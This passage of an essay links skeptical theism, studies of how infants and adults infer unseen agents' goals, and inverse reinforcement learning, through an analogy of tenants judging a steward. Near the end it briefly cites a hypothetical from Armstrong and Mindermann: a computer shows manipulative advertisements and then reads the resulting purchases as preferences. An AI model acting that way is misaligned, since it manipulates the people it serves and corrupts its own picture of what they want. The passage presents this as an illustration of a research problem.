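The same difficulty affects arguments for God's existence based on the world. Climenhaga, in *If We Can’t Tell What Theism Predicts*, counts John Beaudoin and Rob Lovering among the philosophers who have argued that skeptical theists cannot use natural theology, the project of supporting belief in God by reason and observation. For example, the argument that the universe is suited to life because God wanted living creatures assumes that God would probably want them. But if there are goods we know nothing about, then for all we know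 God had a better use for a universe, or some reason to leave it empty. Someone who says we can't guess whether God would permit a fawn to burn therefore has no obvious basis for assuming that he would probably want living creatures.

Ted Poston defends a version of skeptical theism that allows arguments from what God would probably do. He argues that we can know some values while being ignorant of many of God's reasons. If we know that love and understanding are good, we have some reason to expect a good God to make creatures capable of them, even though he may also value things we have never thought of.

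This reply keeps the inference from ends and is close to what Butler said about partial ignorance. But it makes the evils count as evidence again. If we know enough about values to expect creatures who can love, we also know enough to expect their children to be spared death from cancer, unless something prevents that. Poston's theist can say that unseen reasons weaken the second expectation, but must then explain why they don't weaken the first as much.

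It may help him that a good agent needs no further reason to produce something good but does need one to permit something bad. If God is good, then, unseen connections are needed more to explain the evils than to explain the goods. This asymmetry justifies leaving the 0.9 probability that a kind steward would forgive the debts roughly unchanged. It doesn't affect the other half of the ratio, because a grasping steward also needs a further reason to forgive debts, and allowing for such a reason raised the 0.1 to 0.58.

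### Lies told for a good reason

Erik Wielenberg raised a related worry about what God has told us. If God may have an unseen reason to let a child suffer, he may have an unseen reason to tell us something false. Many religious people think they know about a blissful afterlife only because God revealed it. In the encyclopedia's account of the objection, a skeptical theist can't rule out a divine lie by saying he sees no reason for one, because that would be a noseeum inference.

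A similar problem arises over which commands are God's. A believer who can't see why God would care whether he cooks a goat in its mother's milk may conclude that God didn't really forbid it. But here too, his failure to see a reason doesn't show that there is none.

This damages the part of Butler's case that had held up best, his claim that conscience is a message from God about whom he will reward. A greedy steward might already have sent a false letter about the leases, but now it seems that a kind one might too. Suppose he knows that the reservoir is coming and has nearly arranged new farms for everyone, but fears that half the tenants will panic and sell their cattle if they hear too soon. So he writes that good tenants will have their leases renewed. A tenant who is right about his kindness would still be wrong to rely on the letter.

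Bergmann answers that his skepticism only blocks us from arguing that God wouldn't do something because we see no reason for him to do it. We still know that there are trees outside because we see them, and we don't first have to prove that God isn't deceiving us. Some philosophers think that perception gives us knowledge without any such proof. Others think we may trust perception until we have evidence that it has misled us.

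This reply works well for beliefs about trees but less well for beliefs about the afterlife, for which we may have nothing except God's word. The tenants can see that the fields are dry by walking across them, whatever they think of the steward, but they can't check next year's leases that way. They could trust his letter if he had kept earlier promises, but nobody has been able to check earlier promises about the afterlife. Bergmann's reply therefore protects beliefs that never depended on the agent's goodness, and doesn't change how far we can trust Butler's message from conscience.

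### Reasons a demon might have

Morriston uses the idea of an evil creator to test whether appeals to unseen reasons work. He imagines three visitors to our world. They know in advance that its maker has the greatest possible power and knowledge, that the world runs on steady laws, and that it contains creatures who can feel pleasure and pain. They don't know how much of each the creatures feel.

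The first visitor has also learned that a perfectly malicious being, the Demon, made the world. She is surprised to find sunsets and smiling babies, but rightly concludes that the Demon has a malicious reason for them. The second has learned that the maker is perfectly benevolent. He is just as surprised by the misery, and rightly concludes that there is a benevolent reason for it. The third visitor has learned nothing about the maker's character. He reasons that a benevolent maker would have led him to expect a much better world and a malicious one a much worse world, while an indifferent one would have given him no reason to expect either. So he prefers the hypothesis of indifference to the other two.

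The first two visitors are like Philo's man who already has solid grounds for his belief, while the third has to start from the world. A believer in the Demon might tell the third visitor that he is being hasty, because the Demon knows far more than we do and we shouldn't expect to see his reasons for permitting happiness. Until we know how likely he is to have such reasons, the believer says, we can't say how probable the world's happiness is if he made it. This "skeptical demonist" copies the skeptical theist's reply step by step, as Law did more briefly for his evil god.

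Morriston thinks the appeal fails in both cases. The Demon hates happiness, which gives us a strong reason to expect less of it than we find. Some unknown fact might lead us to expect a world as pleasant as ours, but another might lead us to expect an even nastier one than we had supposed. Morriston thinks these unknowns cancel out, so the original reason stands until we have positive grounds for doubting it.

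Perrine replies with a story about Patricia, who gets lost on a factory tour and sees a conveyor belt carrying what look like red widgets. She thinks she is much more likely to see this in a room that makes red widgets than in one that makes white widgets. Then a voice on an intercom tells her that some percentage of the white rooms shine a red light on their widgets, but static drowns out the number. Patricia can no longer reasonably believe that what she sees is much more likely in a red room. The possibility that hardly any of the white rooms have the light doesn't cancel out the possibility that most of them do.

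Perrine is right that unknown facts needn't cancel out. Suppose we first put the probability of an evil at 0.1 if God is good. We then allow a 20% chance of some unknown fact that would raise this to 0.5, and a 20% chance of another that would lower it to zero. The average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16, which is higher than 0.1 because a low probability has more room to rise than to fall. But the same reasoning also raises the low probability of a good if the Demon exists, and the low probability that a grasping steward would forgive debts. Allowing for unknown facts therefore tends to weaken strong evidence, whether it is for or against a good character.

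Patricia also has evidence of a kind that the skeptical theist may lack, because someone who knows the factory has told her that there are red lights in some of the white rooms. If she had only imagined the lights, she would have had much less reason to change her mind. Similarly, the tenant who has seen a meadow come up green has evidence that the tenant who just can't rule out a hidden reason does not.

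Perrine describes what we do and don't know more carefully than many skeptical theists do. He thinks we should be very confident that we know some of the goods God values and some of the evils he dislikes, but have middling to low confidence that we can see how those goods are connected with particular evils. He thinks we should be as uncertain as possible about whether we know all the goods and their relative importance, or all the connections. He supports this by comparing God to an expert in a field we partly understand. If you know a little about engineering, you can name some of the things a bridge designer will care about, but you can't be sure that your list is complete or say how she will weigh each item.

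Perrine considers the supposition that every evil we observe has a justifying good that we either don't know about or don't recognise as justifying it. If these goods exist only because the evils do, the supposition entails that the evils exist. So if the supposition is very probable given a good God, the evils don't count strongly against such a God. Perrine argues that we can't reasonably say the supposition isn't very probable.

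But the supposition already includes the evils, so it can't be more probable than they are. Anyone who leaves open that it is very probable given a good God must also leave open that a good God would very probably permit these evils, which Morriston denies. Morriston anticipated this when he wrote that our judgment about hidden reasons should follow from how surprising the evils are, not the other way around. Perrine would answer that his comparison with an expert gives us a separate reason to be cautious. It does, but how much caution it calls for depends on how much we think we know about what God values, and he has said that we know some of it with confidence.

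Perrine also argues, without relying on skeptical theism, that we can't tell what mixture of happiness and suffering to expect if the creator is indifferent, either. The facts that Morriston's visitors start with fit any mixture, from a world where everything suffers to one where nothing does. To say which is most likely, we would have to know how such worlds are distributed among all the possible ones. If Perrine is right, we can't use suffering (Rowe's fawn) as evidence for indifference over benevolence, or happiness (Paley's peach) as evidence against indifference.

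Unseen reasons help theism more if the rival view is that nobody made the world. A grasping steward or a Demon could also have unseen reasons, but if there is no maker, there is nobody to have them. Allowing for such reasons then makes suffering more probable if God is good, but doesn't change its probability if there is no maker. This gives Butler his asymmetry, but it only weakens the objection and is not evidence that God is good. Butler was also writing for people who already believed in a maker.

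### Not knowing what theism predicts

Some skeptical theists go further than Perrine and say we have no idea how probable the world's evils are if God exists. Bergmann has written that no value or range between 0 and 1 seems right for this probability. Climenhaga argues that anyone who accepts this must also give up any claim to know that God probably exists.

He first supposes, for illustration, that theism has a probability of 90% before we consider evil, and that the evils we observe have a probability of 1 in 10 if there is no God. If their probability is 1 in 1,000 if there is a God, the probability of theism falls to about 8%. The skeptical theist says that we don't know how probable these evils are if there is a God. But if that probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, the probability of theism after we consider evil could be anything from 0 to about 98.9%.

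Further evidence for God can't fix this. In the equation for the odds, it multiplies a figure that may be zero, so the result may still be zero. If someone can prove that God and evil are compatible, the figure isn't zero, but it may be arbitrarily close to zero. In Climenhaga's example, even if you prayed for a sign and the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, you still couldn't say that God probably exists.

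The tenant would have the same problem if he had no idea whether a kind steward would close the mill. The forgiven debts give odds of 9 to 1 in favour of kindness, and a grasping steward would close the mill with probability 0.6. If the probability for a kind steward could be anything from 0 to 1, the final odds could be anything from 0 to 15 to 1, which puts the probability of kindness between 0 and about 94%. If the steward then does something else that is as strong evidence of kindness as forgiving the debts, the top of the range rises to over 99%, but the bottom stays at 0.

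Climenhaga argues that this argument doesn't apply to everything whose probability given God we don't know. Someone may have no idea how likely she was to tie her left shoe first this morning, but she can know that God's existence makes no difference to that probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The skeptical theist can't say this about evil, because he denies that we can compare its probability given God with its probability given anything else.

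Another objection is that we sometimes know one probability without knowing others mathematically related to it. I know a fair coin will land heads with probability 1/2, even if I can't say how probable it is that it will land heads now and in 53 of the next 100 tosses. Climenhaga accepts this but thinks theism is different, because God is supposed to be the source of the world, and we judge a proposed cause by how well it predicts its effects. For example, if someone draws a white ball from one of two urns, we can't work out which urn it probably came from without knowing how many white balls each contains.

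A skeptical theist could also say that it is reasonable to believe in God as long as theism may, for all we know, be highly probable. But an atheist could use the same rule to believe that there is no God. The rule would even allow us to believe that a meteorite will wipe out most of humanity tomorrow. That would be a great evil, so its probability given God should be as unknown as that of other great evils, and it could then be at least as probable as theism.

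Sober makes a similar complaint, remarking that if we call God's purposes a mystery, we save theism from the evidence of evil by making theism untestable. If a hypothesis gives the evidence no definite probability, the evidence can't favour either it or a rival. This follows from his demand for independent evidence of a designer's goals and abilities, and it applies to Butler's claim that anything may be necessary for anything else.

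Skeptical theists can avoid both complaints by claiming less. Perrine says he isn't completely ignorant of the probabilities, and that if every evil we knew of seemed pointless, this would count against God. Climenhaga suggests that our ignorance of God's reasons might make us think the evils more probable, given God, than we otherwise would. The tenant did this when he raised the likelihood of the closure on kindness from 0.1 to 0.42. A definite allowance for hidden reasons preserves the form of Butler's argument, because it can weaken the objection and still leave odds for the favourable evidence to multiply. But the tenant then has to defend a figure, or at least a range, and consider how hidden reasons would affect the debts.

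### Belief that doesn't depend on the agent's conduct

Many religious people don't think they inferred God's goodness from anything. Some philosophers, including Alvin Plantinga, defend *reformed epistemology*, the view that belief in God can be reasonable without an argument, much as it is reasonable to trust your memory of what you had for breakfast. The encyclopedia suggests this view as an option for skeptical theists who worry that their own skepticism undermines natural theology.

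Someone with grounds of this kind is in the position of Philo's first man, or of the family with the cousin. She can attribute the evils to reasons she can't see, and the objections about what God would make don't affect her, since she never argued from what he made. If her belief depends on a revelation, she still has to answer Wielenberg. She also has to answer the believer in the Demon, who might claim an equally direct awareness of malice, though few people have ever claimed this.

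Even so, she can't just say that the probability of the evils is wholly unknown. It matters what her grounds already take into account. Suppose the cousin wrote his letter before the mill closed. The family then has a strong prior, but they still need some idea of how likely a kind steward would be to close a mill. If they have none, Climenhaga's argument applies to them too. If the cousin instead wrote afterwards, knowing everything the family knows about the mill, and still vouched for the steward, they can rely on his judgment without working out the likelihoods themselves. Climenhaga allows for a case like this, in which we learn independently how probable theism is on all our evidence. But he points out that the independent grounds would then answer the argument from evil, and our inability to judge God's reasons would add nothing to that answer.

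So a believer may be able to keep her confidence in God's goodness this way, and may be entitled to it, but she no longer infers his character from his ends. The family with the later letter would believe in the steward's kindness even if they had never seen a drain or heard about the debts. The other tenants have no cousin to write to, and must judge the steward by what he does.

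## How people infer the aims of agents they cannot see

Most tenants would form an opinion of the steward within a few weeks, even without a cousin to consult. Psychologists study this kind of judgment in much simpler cases, where they control what the agent does and how much of it participants see. These experiments show what people conclude but seldom whether they are right, because the agents are usually puppets or dots on a screen, which have no aims.

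### The beanbag and the hand

Infants seem to infer an unseen agent from an effect before they can talk. In *Secret Agents*, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) first tested forty 12-month-olds. Each infant played with a red beanbag, then sat facing a small stage and saw the beanbag fly over a low wall from out of sight. The experimenter repeated the throw until the infant lost interest or had seen ten throws. Then, after the beanbag had landed, half the infants saw a human arm reach onto the stage, sometimes from the side the beanbag had come from and sometimes from the other.

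Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. These infants looked for 8.1 seconds on average when the arm came from the opposite side to the beanbag, and 6.1 seconds when it came from the same side. The other half saw a toy train roll in instead of an arm, and looked for about the same time whichever side it came from. So the infants seem to have expected a person, not just any object, where the beanbag came from.

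In the second experiment, a furry puppet with legs and eyes replaced the beanbag. Sixteen infants first watched it jump across the stage, apparently by itself. When it later flew over the wall, they didn't look longer at an arm on the wrong side than at one on the correct side, presumably because something that can jump doesn't need to be thrown. In a third experiment, forty 10-month-olds had the same expectation about the beanbag as the older infants. Half of them had never touched it and had only seen it lying still, so they hadn't learned to associate it with hands during the visit.

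Hume's Philo would ask what experience this expectation came from. Saxe and colleagues suggest that infants may know that hands are the right shape for throwing, have often seen hands move things, or already think of hands as belonging to agents with goals. Their experiments couldn't decide between these explanations. Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey later found, in *Knowing Who Dunnit* (2007), that 9.5-month-olds used the position of an unfamiliar puppet, as well as a hand, to predict what would happen next. Familiarity with hands therefore can't be the whole explanation, although infants may be extending what they know about people to other things that act.

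It is also unclear whether the infants thought the hidden person wanted anything. Saxe and colleagues think the infants may have attributed a goal to the person, such as getting the beanbag over the wall, but say this needs further work to establish.

### Why she used her head

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested in 2002 whether infants consider an agent's reasons for choosing a means. In their experiment, a woman bent forward and lit a lamp by touching it with her forehead. A week later, the experimenters gave the lamp to 14-month-olds who had watched her. When her hands had been free, 69% of the infants tried using their own heads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands, only 21% did.

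Gergely and his colleagues concluded that infants expect people to use efficient means. A woman with her hands full has to use her head, so an infant with free hands needn't copy her. But if her hands are free and she still uses her head, doing so may have an advantage that the infant can't see. On this interpretation, the infants allowed for a hidden reason behind an odd-looking act, as Butler recommends.

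Only 27 infants took part, and other researchers have proposed simpler explanations. Bekkering later worked with Paulus and others on the idea that infants copy movements that match what their own bodies do. Infants put their hands on the table for support when they bend down to a lamp, but the woman in the blanket hadn't done this. In a test that Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) describe in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, the adult's hands were on the table but each held a ball, and infants still often copied the head touch. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) had already argued, in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, that the evidence for the matching idea could be explained in other ways.

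Alternatively, the blanket may have distracted the infants. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, tested 58 infants and first repeated the original result. Ten out of 14 copied the woman when her hands were free, and four out of 14 when she was holding the blanket. For a third group, she wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up, so the infants were used to it by the time she lit the lamp. Eleven out of 15 then copied her, although they had had longer to notice that she couldn't use her hands. This is hard to explain if infants copy only actions that a constraint can't account for. Posture doesn't easily explain it either, because her hands weren't on the table.

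The experimenters also tried to distract infants by placing red smiley faces beside a woman whose hands were free. Eight of the 15 infants copied her, a rate that didn't differ significantly from that of either original group.

Two of the original authors have since changed their explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely tested 69 infants and found the original difference only when the woman looked at the infant and spoke before lighting the lamp. When she ignored the infant, whether her hands were free made no significant difference. The blanket was the same in both situations, so they doubt that distraction explains the result, although the infants she ignored watched from about twice as far away. They now think that infants treat an action addressed to them as a lesson in how people use the lamp, and learn it even if it seems inefficient.

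They also criticise the earlier explanation because it can't be refuted. The researchers took both copying the woman and not copying her as evidence that infants expected efficiency. A tenant makes the same mistake if he says that the steward's favours show kindness and that the harm the steward does him shows kindness with a hidden reason.

Heimann and colleagues tested another 63 children. Nearly half copied the head touch, but copying did not differ significantly between visible and covered hands. The adult in their study didn't pretend to be cold, so the children may not have seen the covered hands as a constraint. It therefore remains uncertain what one-year-olds assume about efficiency. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that by age five, children explain actions through beliefs and desires, assuming that people plan to get the most benefit for the least effort, but they leave open how this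 ability originates.

### Working back from a path to a goal

The evidence about adults is clearer. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals by running a theory of planning in reverse. If we know where an agent wants to go and what is in its way, we can work out which paths it would probably take. Bayes' rule lets us reason in the other direction, from the path to the goal:

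P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

To calculate the likelihood of a path, the model assumes that an agent wants to reach its goal with a low total penalty. In a maze drawn on a grid, the penalty is 1 for a straight step or for standing still, and √2 for a diagonal step. The agent chooses each step with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is minus the expected total penalty for reaching the goal that way. The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. If β is zero, the agent moves at random, and if β is very large, it almost always takes the best step.

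Suppose an agent makes a single choice between going through a gap in a wall and going around the end of it. If it wants to reach A, the two routes take equal effort. If it wants to reach B, going around takes 2 more units of effort. We see it go around. With β at 2, the probability of going around is about 0.018 for an agent heading for B and 0.5 for one heading for A, so the likelihood ratio is about 28 to 1 in favour of A. With β at 0.5, the probability that an agent heading for B goes around rises to about 0.27, and the ratio falls to about 1.9 to 1.

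In the first experiment, 16 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology watched animations of dots moving through mazes. The experimenters said the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving toward a goal. The animations stopped partway, and people rated how likely the alien was to be heading for goal A, B or C. When an alien went around a wall that had a gap in it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even if the alien's latest steps suited both goals equally well.

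Another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third experiment, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared these judgments with three versions of their model and with a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it has just moved toward. The table gives the correlation of each model version and the rule with people's average judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

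| Assumption about the agent | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It may change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths clearly led toward one goal. It failed mainly when the alien's latest steps were ambiguous and people had to remember its earlier ones. It also did much worse at predicting routes.

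No single version of the model did best in all three experiments, so people must be flexible about what kinds of goal an agent can have. But Baker and colleagues point out that a long enough series of intermediate goals would fit any path perfectly. Their model avoids this problem by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, as the tenants must do with the theory that the steward means to ruin them in year ten.

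These people had a much easier task than the tenants. They knew they were watching an agent, and in the first two experiments they also knew its possible goals. The models also assumed the agent could see the whole maze. The tenants would have to work out what the steward knew and what he might want.

### Inferring a visit from what it left behind

The tenants also seldom see the steward act. They find a drain or a locked door and have to imagine what happened. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of Our Past*, note that theories of how people understand each other are usually about appearance and behaviour, but we also learn about people from the objects they leave behind. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in an early report on their research titled *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, give the examples of a chewed pencil, which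 suggests somebody was anxious, and an open door, which suggests somebody left in a hurry.

Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, suggest that we make these inferences by mentally reconstructing what the person did. They built this idea into a model of the same general kind as Baker's and report that its predictions closely matched people's judgments. An inference of this sort has to average over the things the person might have done:

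P(trace | goal) = sum over paths of P(trace | path) × P(path | goal)

The first probability on the right depends on how objects behave, and the second on how people do. Suppose the tenants find fresh candle wax on a stair in the closed mill. Somebody came in at night by the yard door or the river door, and was going to either the wheel-pit or the room where the steward keeps the cash box. The way to the wheel-pit uses the stair from either door, but the way to the cash box uses it only from the river door. Suppose also that both doors are equally likely, and that a candle carried up the stair drips on it four times in ten. The probability of finding wax there is then 0.4 if the visitor wanted the wheel-pit and 0.2 if he wanted the cash box, so the wax favours the wheel-pit by 2 to 1.

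The tenants can also infer something about the route from the wax. If they began by thinking both destinations and both doors equally likely, the probability that the visitor used the river door is now two-thirds. But all this assumes he took the direct route. If he had wandered around the building looking for a light, they could infer very little from the wax about what he wanted.

### From an aim to a character

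Aims that concern other people tell us more about character. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues) extended the planning model to situations where one agent may be helping or hindering another, such as one trying to climb a hill. The observer assumes that the first agent acts fairly efficiently and has some idea of what the second is trying to do. This model explained people's judgments better than one based on simple visual cues.

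Helping somebody up a hill is still a single aim, and an agent might do it for pay. Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier argued in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (2015) that people who hear about a wrong are often less interested in the harm than in what the act reveals about the person. In an earlier experiment, David Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier described two men who had each discovered that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat his girlfriend, and the other beat her cat. People thought that beating the woman was the worse act, but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character.

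These judgments are consistent because they answer different questions. One is about how much harm an act does, and the other is about how much more probable the act is from a cruel person than from an ordinary one. Suppose the steward evicts a family that owes two years' rent and refuses to let the youngest child take a wooden horse. The eviction does far more harm, but keeping the horse may be stronger evidence of cruelty. To use invented numbers, a cruel steward might evict the family with probability 0.6 and an ordinary one with probability 0.3, a ratio of only 2. If a cruel steward would keep the horse with probability 0.3 and an ordinary one with probability 0.01, the ratio is 30. Like filling in a good tenant's well, keeping the horse serves no obvious end except harm.

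The experiment shows which acts people find revealing. To know whether people are right, we would have to see how the two men treated others later. The judgment also depends on what people assume about the agent's reasons. If the steward kept the horse because he feared it would spread the scarlet fever that had killed the previous tenants' children, he did it to protect the child.

### When the agent doesn't act efficiently

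In these cases, people know very little about the agent's method, so they assume the agent does roughly what they would do if they wanted the same thing, and they judge what is quick or difficult by their own standards. Baker and colleagues never told people that a longer path takes an alien more effort. They built their model on the assumption that people take this for granted, and they say researchers still need to test that assumption directly.

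The second experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests what happens when people are less sure how an agent decides what to do. Its instructions said that the scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". The model in which goals can change fitted people's judgments best with β at 0.5, down from 2 in the first experiment. In the example of the wall, that change reduces the ratio from 28 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. People seem to have treated each move as weaker evidence of a goal. But Baker and colleagues say that the instructions are only one possible cause. Another is that it may be harder to judge what an agent wanted earlier than what it wants now.

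Even moderate doubt about an agent's method can make its route much weaker evidence of its aim. Suppose the agent at the wall is equally likely to choose well, with β at 2, or to pick routes at random. The probability that it goes around if it wants B is then the average of 0.018 and 0.5, or about 0.26, and the ratio in favour of A is only 1.9. Watching it go around the same wall again hardly helps, because the ratio never rises above 2 however often it does so. An agent that picks at random is as likely to keep going around when it wants B as when it wants A. We would learn more by watching it cross open ground toward something we know it wants. If it goes straight there, it probably isn't moving at random, and the detour around the wall becomes good evidence again.

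People can also explain a detour by revising the goal they attribute to the agent while still assuming that it acts efficiently. Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman walking down a street who stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. In their third experiment, when an alien repeatedly went out of its way to pass through the same spot, people inferred that it wanted to go there, though nothing marked the spot as a goal.

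Inferring an aim from a repeated destination is usually sensible, because random mistakes seldom take someone to the same place every time. But a mistaken belief can do so. Suppose a steward has an old map that doesn't show the new footbridge, so every Friday he rides a mile upstream to cross at the ford. A tenant who sees him there each week will grow more confident that he has business at the ford. The tenant is assuming that the steward knows about the bridge. He could watch for a year without discovering his mistake, because a steward with secret business at the ford would take the same road.

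## Why behaviour alone does not fix an agent's goals

The tenant at the ford can't correct his mistake by watching for longer. Researchers in machine learning have proved that even someone who saw everything the steward did, in every situation, couldn't work out what the steward wanted without already knowing something about how the steward makes decisions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each state or act, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high total. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. The observer knows the environment, meaning the states the agent can be in, the acts open to it, and how likely each act is to lead from one state to another. The observer may also know the agent's *policy*, a full description of what it does in every situation.

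Nobody has a steward's full policy. If even that would not be enough to tell what he wanted, his tenants can't tell from just the few acts they have seen.

### Many rewards for one policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the agent plans perfectly, and found that many reward functions would still explain the same policy. One of these gives zero reward to everything. It fits every policy because no action earns more than any other.

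The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains how Ng and Russell described the whole set. Call the act that the agent chooses in each state a₁. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other act a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. Each P is a table of the probabilities that an act leads from one state to another, and I is the identity matrix. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number below 1, for every step it has to wait. The part of the formula from the second bracket onwards gives the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps to its policy. The condition is that the chosen act leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other act would. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds.

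Among the rewards that passed this test, Ng and Russell preferred those that made the chosen act much better than the next best one, and those that were zero in most states. These rules give a usable answer, but the agent's behaviour does not show that its real reward function follows them.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are better than others. Neither does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can assign any number to each state. In effect, it rewards the agent for entering a state and penalises it for leaving. Suppose the steward feels a thrill whenever he enters the orchard and a matching pang whenever he leaves. Over the long run these cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where he starts, so he takes the same walks he would take without those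 feelings.

Recent work states the limits more exactly for agents that choose well but with some randomness. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says that behaviour fixes the rewards for acts only up to shaping, however much data we have. If the rewards depend only on the agent's state, and the environment meets a further condition, behaviour fixes them up to an added constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that we can also change the rewards in situations the agent never reaches without changing its behaviour.

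*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit such an agent. We can pick any long-run value for each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy. For example, if an agent's only choice is between two doors and it takes one of them 80% of the time, that door's reward must exceed the other's by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The two rewards could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100.

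Other ambiguities matter when circumstances change. Suppose a lever gives food half the time and water the other half, and pulling it takes half a point of effort. One rat gets 1 point from either, while another gets 2 points from food and none from water. Both rats average 1 point per pull, so both pull the lever. If it starts to give only water, the first rat will keep pulling and the second will stop. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for the usual planners the ambiguity does no harm as long as we use the inferred reward in the environment where we learned it, but that the reward isn't guaranteed to work in a new one.

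Watching the agent in several environments helps us infer its goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in where actions lead, the inferred reward will carry over to new environments even though it isn't completely identified. Inference is harder when agents respond to each other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a game in which one player responds to another. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies may be unable to recover the responding player's reward, or even one that would produce nearly the same responses.

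### Any goal fits any behaviour

These results depend on knowing the agent's *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where the planner is unknown. They let the planner be any function from reward functions to policies, so it includes all the agent's skill and biases. They assumed that the observer knows the environment and the full policy, and looked for pairs of planner and reward function that would produce that policy.

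Any reward function fits any policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy.

Suppose an agent stands before two doors with food behind one of them, and always takes the door with the food. Here are three explanations:

| How it chooses | Reward for the food door | Reward for the other door | Food on the left | Food on the right |
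|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the door with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Goes left | Goes right |
| Takes the door with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Goes left | Goes right |
| Follows a fixed habit and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | Goes left | Goes right |

The first agent wants food and plans well. The second wants to avoid food but always chooses the worst possible plan, so it gets the food every time. The third doesn't want anything.

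Swapping the doors can't separate the three explanations. If we had only ever seen food on the left, the swap would teach us something, because an agent with a habit of turning left would now miss the food. But the full policy already tells us that this agent goes right when the food is on the right, so the habit has to be one of going wherever the food is. Adding a third door or feeding the agent first doesn't help either, because the full policy includes what the agent does in those situations too, and we can extend each explanation to match.

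Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these degenerate, and every policy has three of them. One combines an indifferent planner, which ignores rewards, with a reward of zero. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the act with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. The third reverses both the greedy planner and its reward.

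With the doors, the greedy explanation is also the sensible one, because the agent makes only one choice. If the food door were locked and the key hung at the far end of a corridor, we would naturally say that the agent walks away from the food because it wants the key, and wants the key because it wants the food. The greedy explanation treats every means as an end, so the agent enjoys each step down the corridor, then enjoys lifting the key off its hook, and so on.

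We can write the problem as a likelihood:

P(policy | reward) = sum over planners of P(policy | reward, planner) × P(planner)

The tenants used the same kind of average when they didn't know whether the steward had surveyed the mill. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we can't calculate the likelihood until we assign probabilities to the planners. We can't get those probabilities from the policy, because every reward fits it under some planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's claim that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what an agent wants is a fact about the agent, but it fits someone who has to decide which of another person's acts to count as mistakes.

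The choice between the three explanations matters if we want to help the agent. A helper who accepts the second explanation will lock the food away, believing that the agent longs for someone to do so. The choice doesn't matter if we only want to predict what the agent will do, because all three explanations predict that it will go to the food.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper might do. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. If the helper can't rule out any reward function, then every policy it could follow has, for some reward function, a regret of at least half the largest possible. Suppose the rewards for the doors can be anything from −1 to 1. The largest regret is 2, which happens when the agent gets 1 from one door and −1 from the other, and the helper opens the wrong one. A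 helper that always opens the food door risks this, while tossing a coin keeps its expected regret to at most 1. No policy has a better worst case, so tossing a coin is the safest course without assumptions about the planner, even for a helper that has watched the agent all its life.

Helpers can also change the behaviour they learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a computer that shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the product, infers that they like it. A person's full policy includes what they would do if drugged or coerced, and we can always find a reward function that makes the coerced behaviour look like what they wanted.

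### Why simplicity doesn't help

The tenants gave a low prior probability to the theory that the steward is waiting until year ten to ruin them, and so rejected it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't similarly let us reject the agent that hates food and plans perfectly badly.

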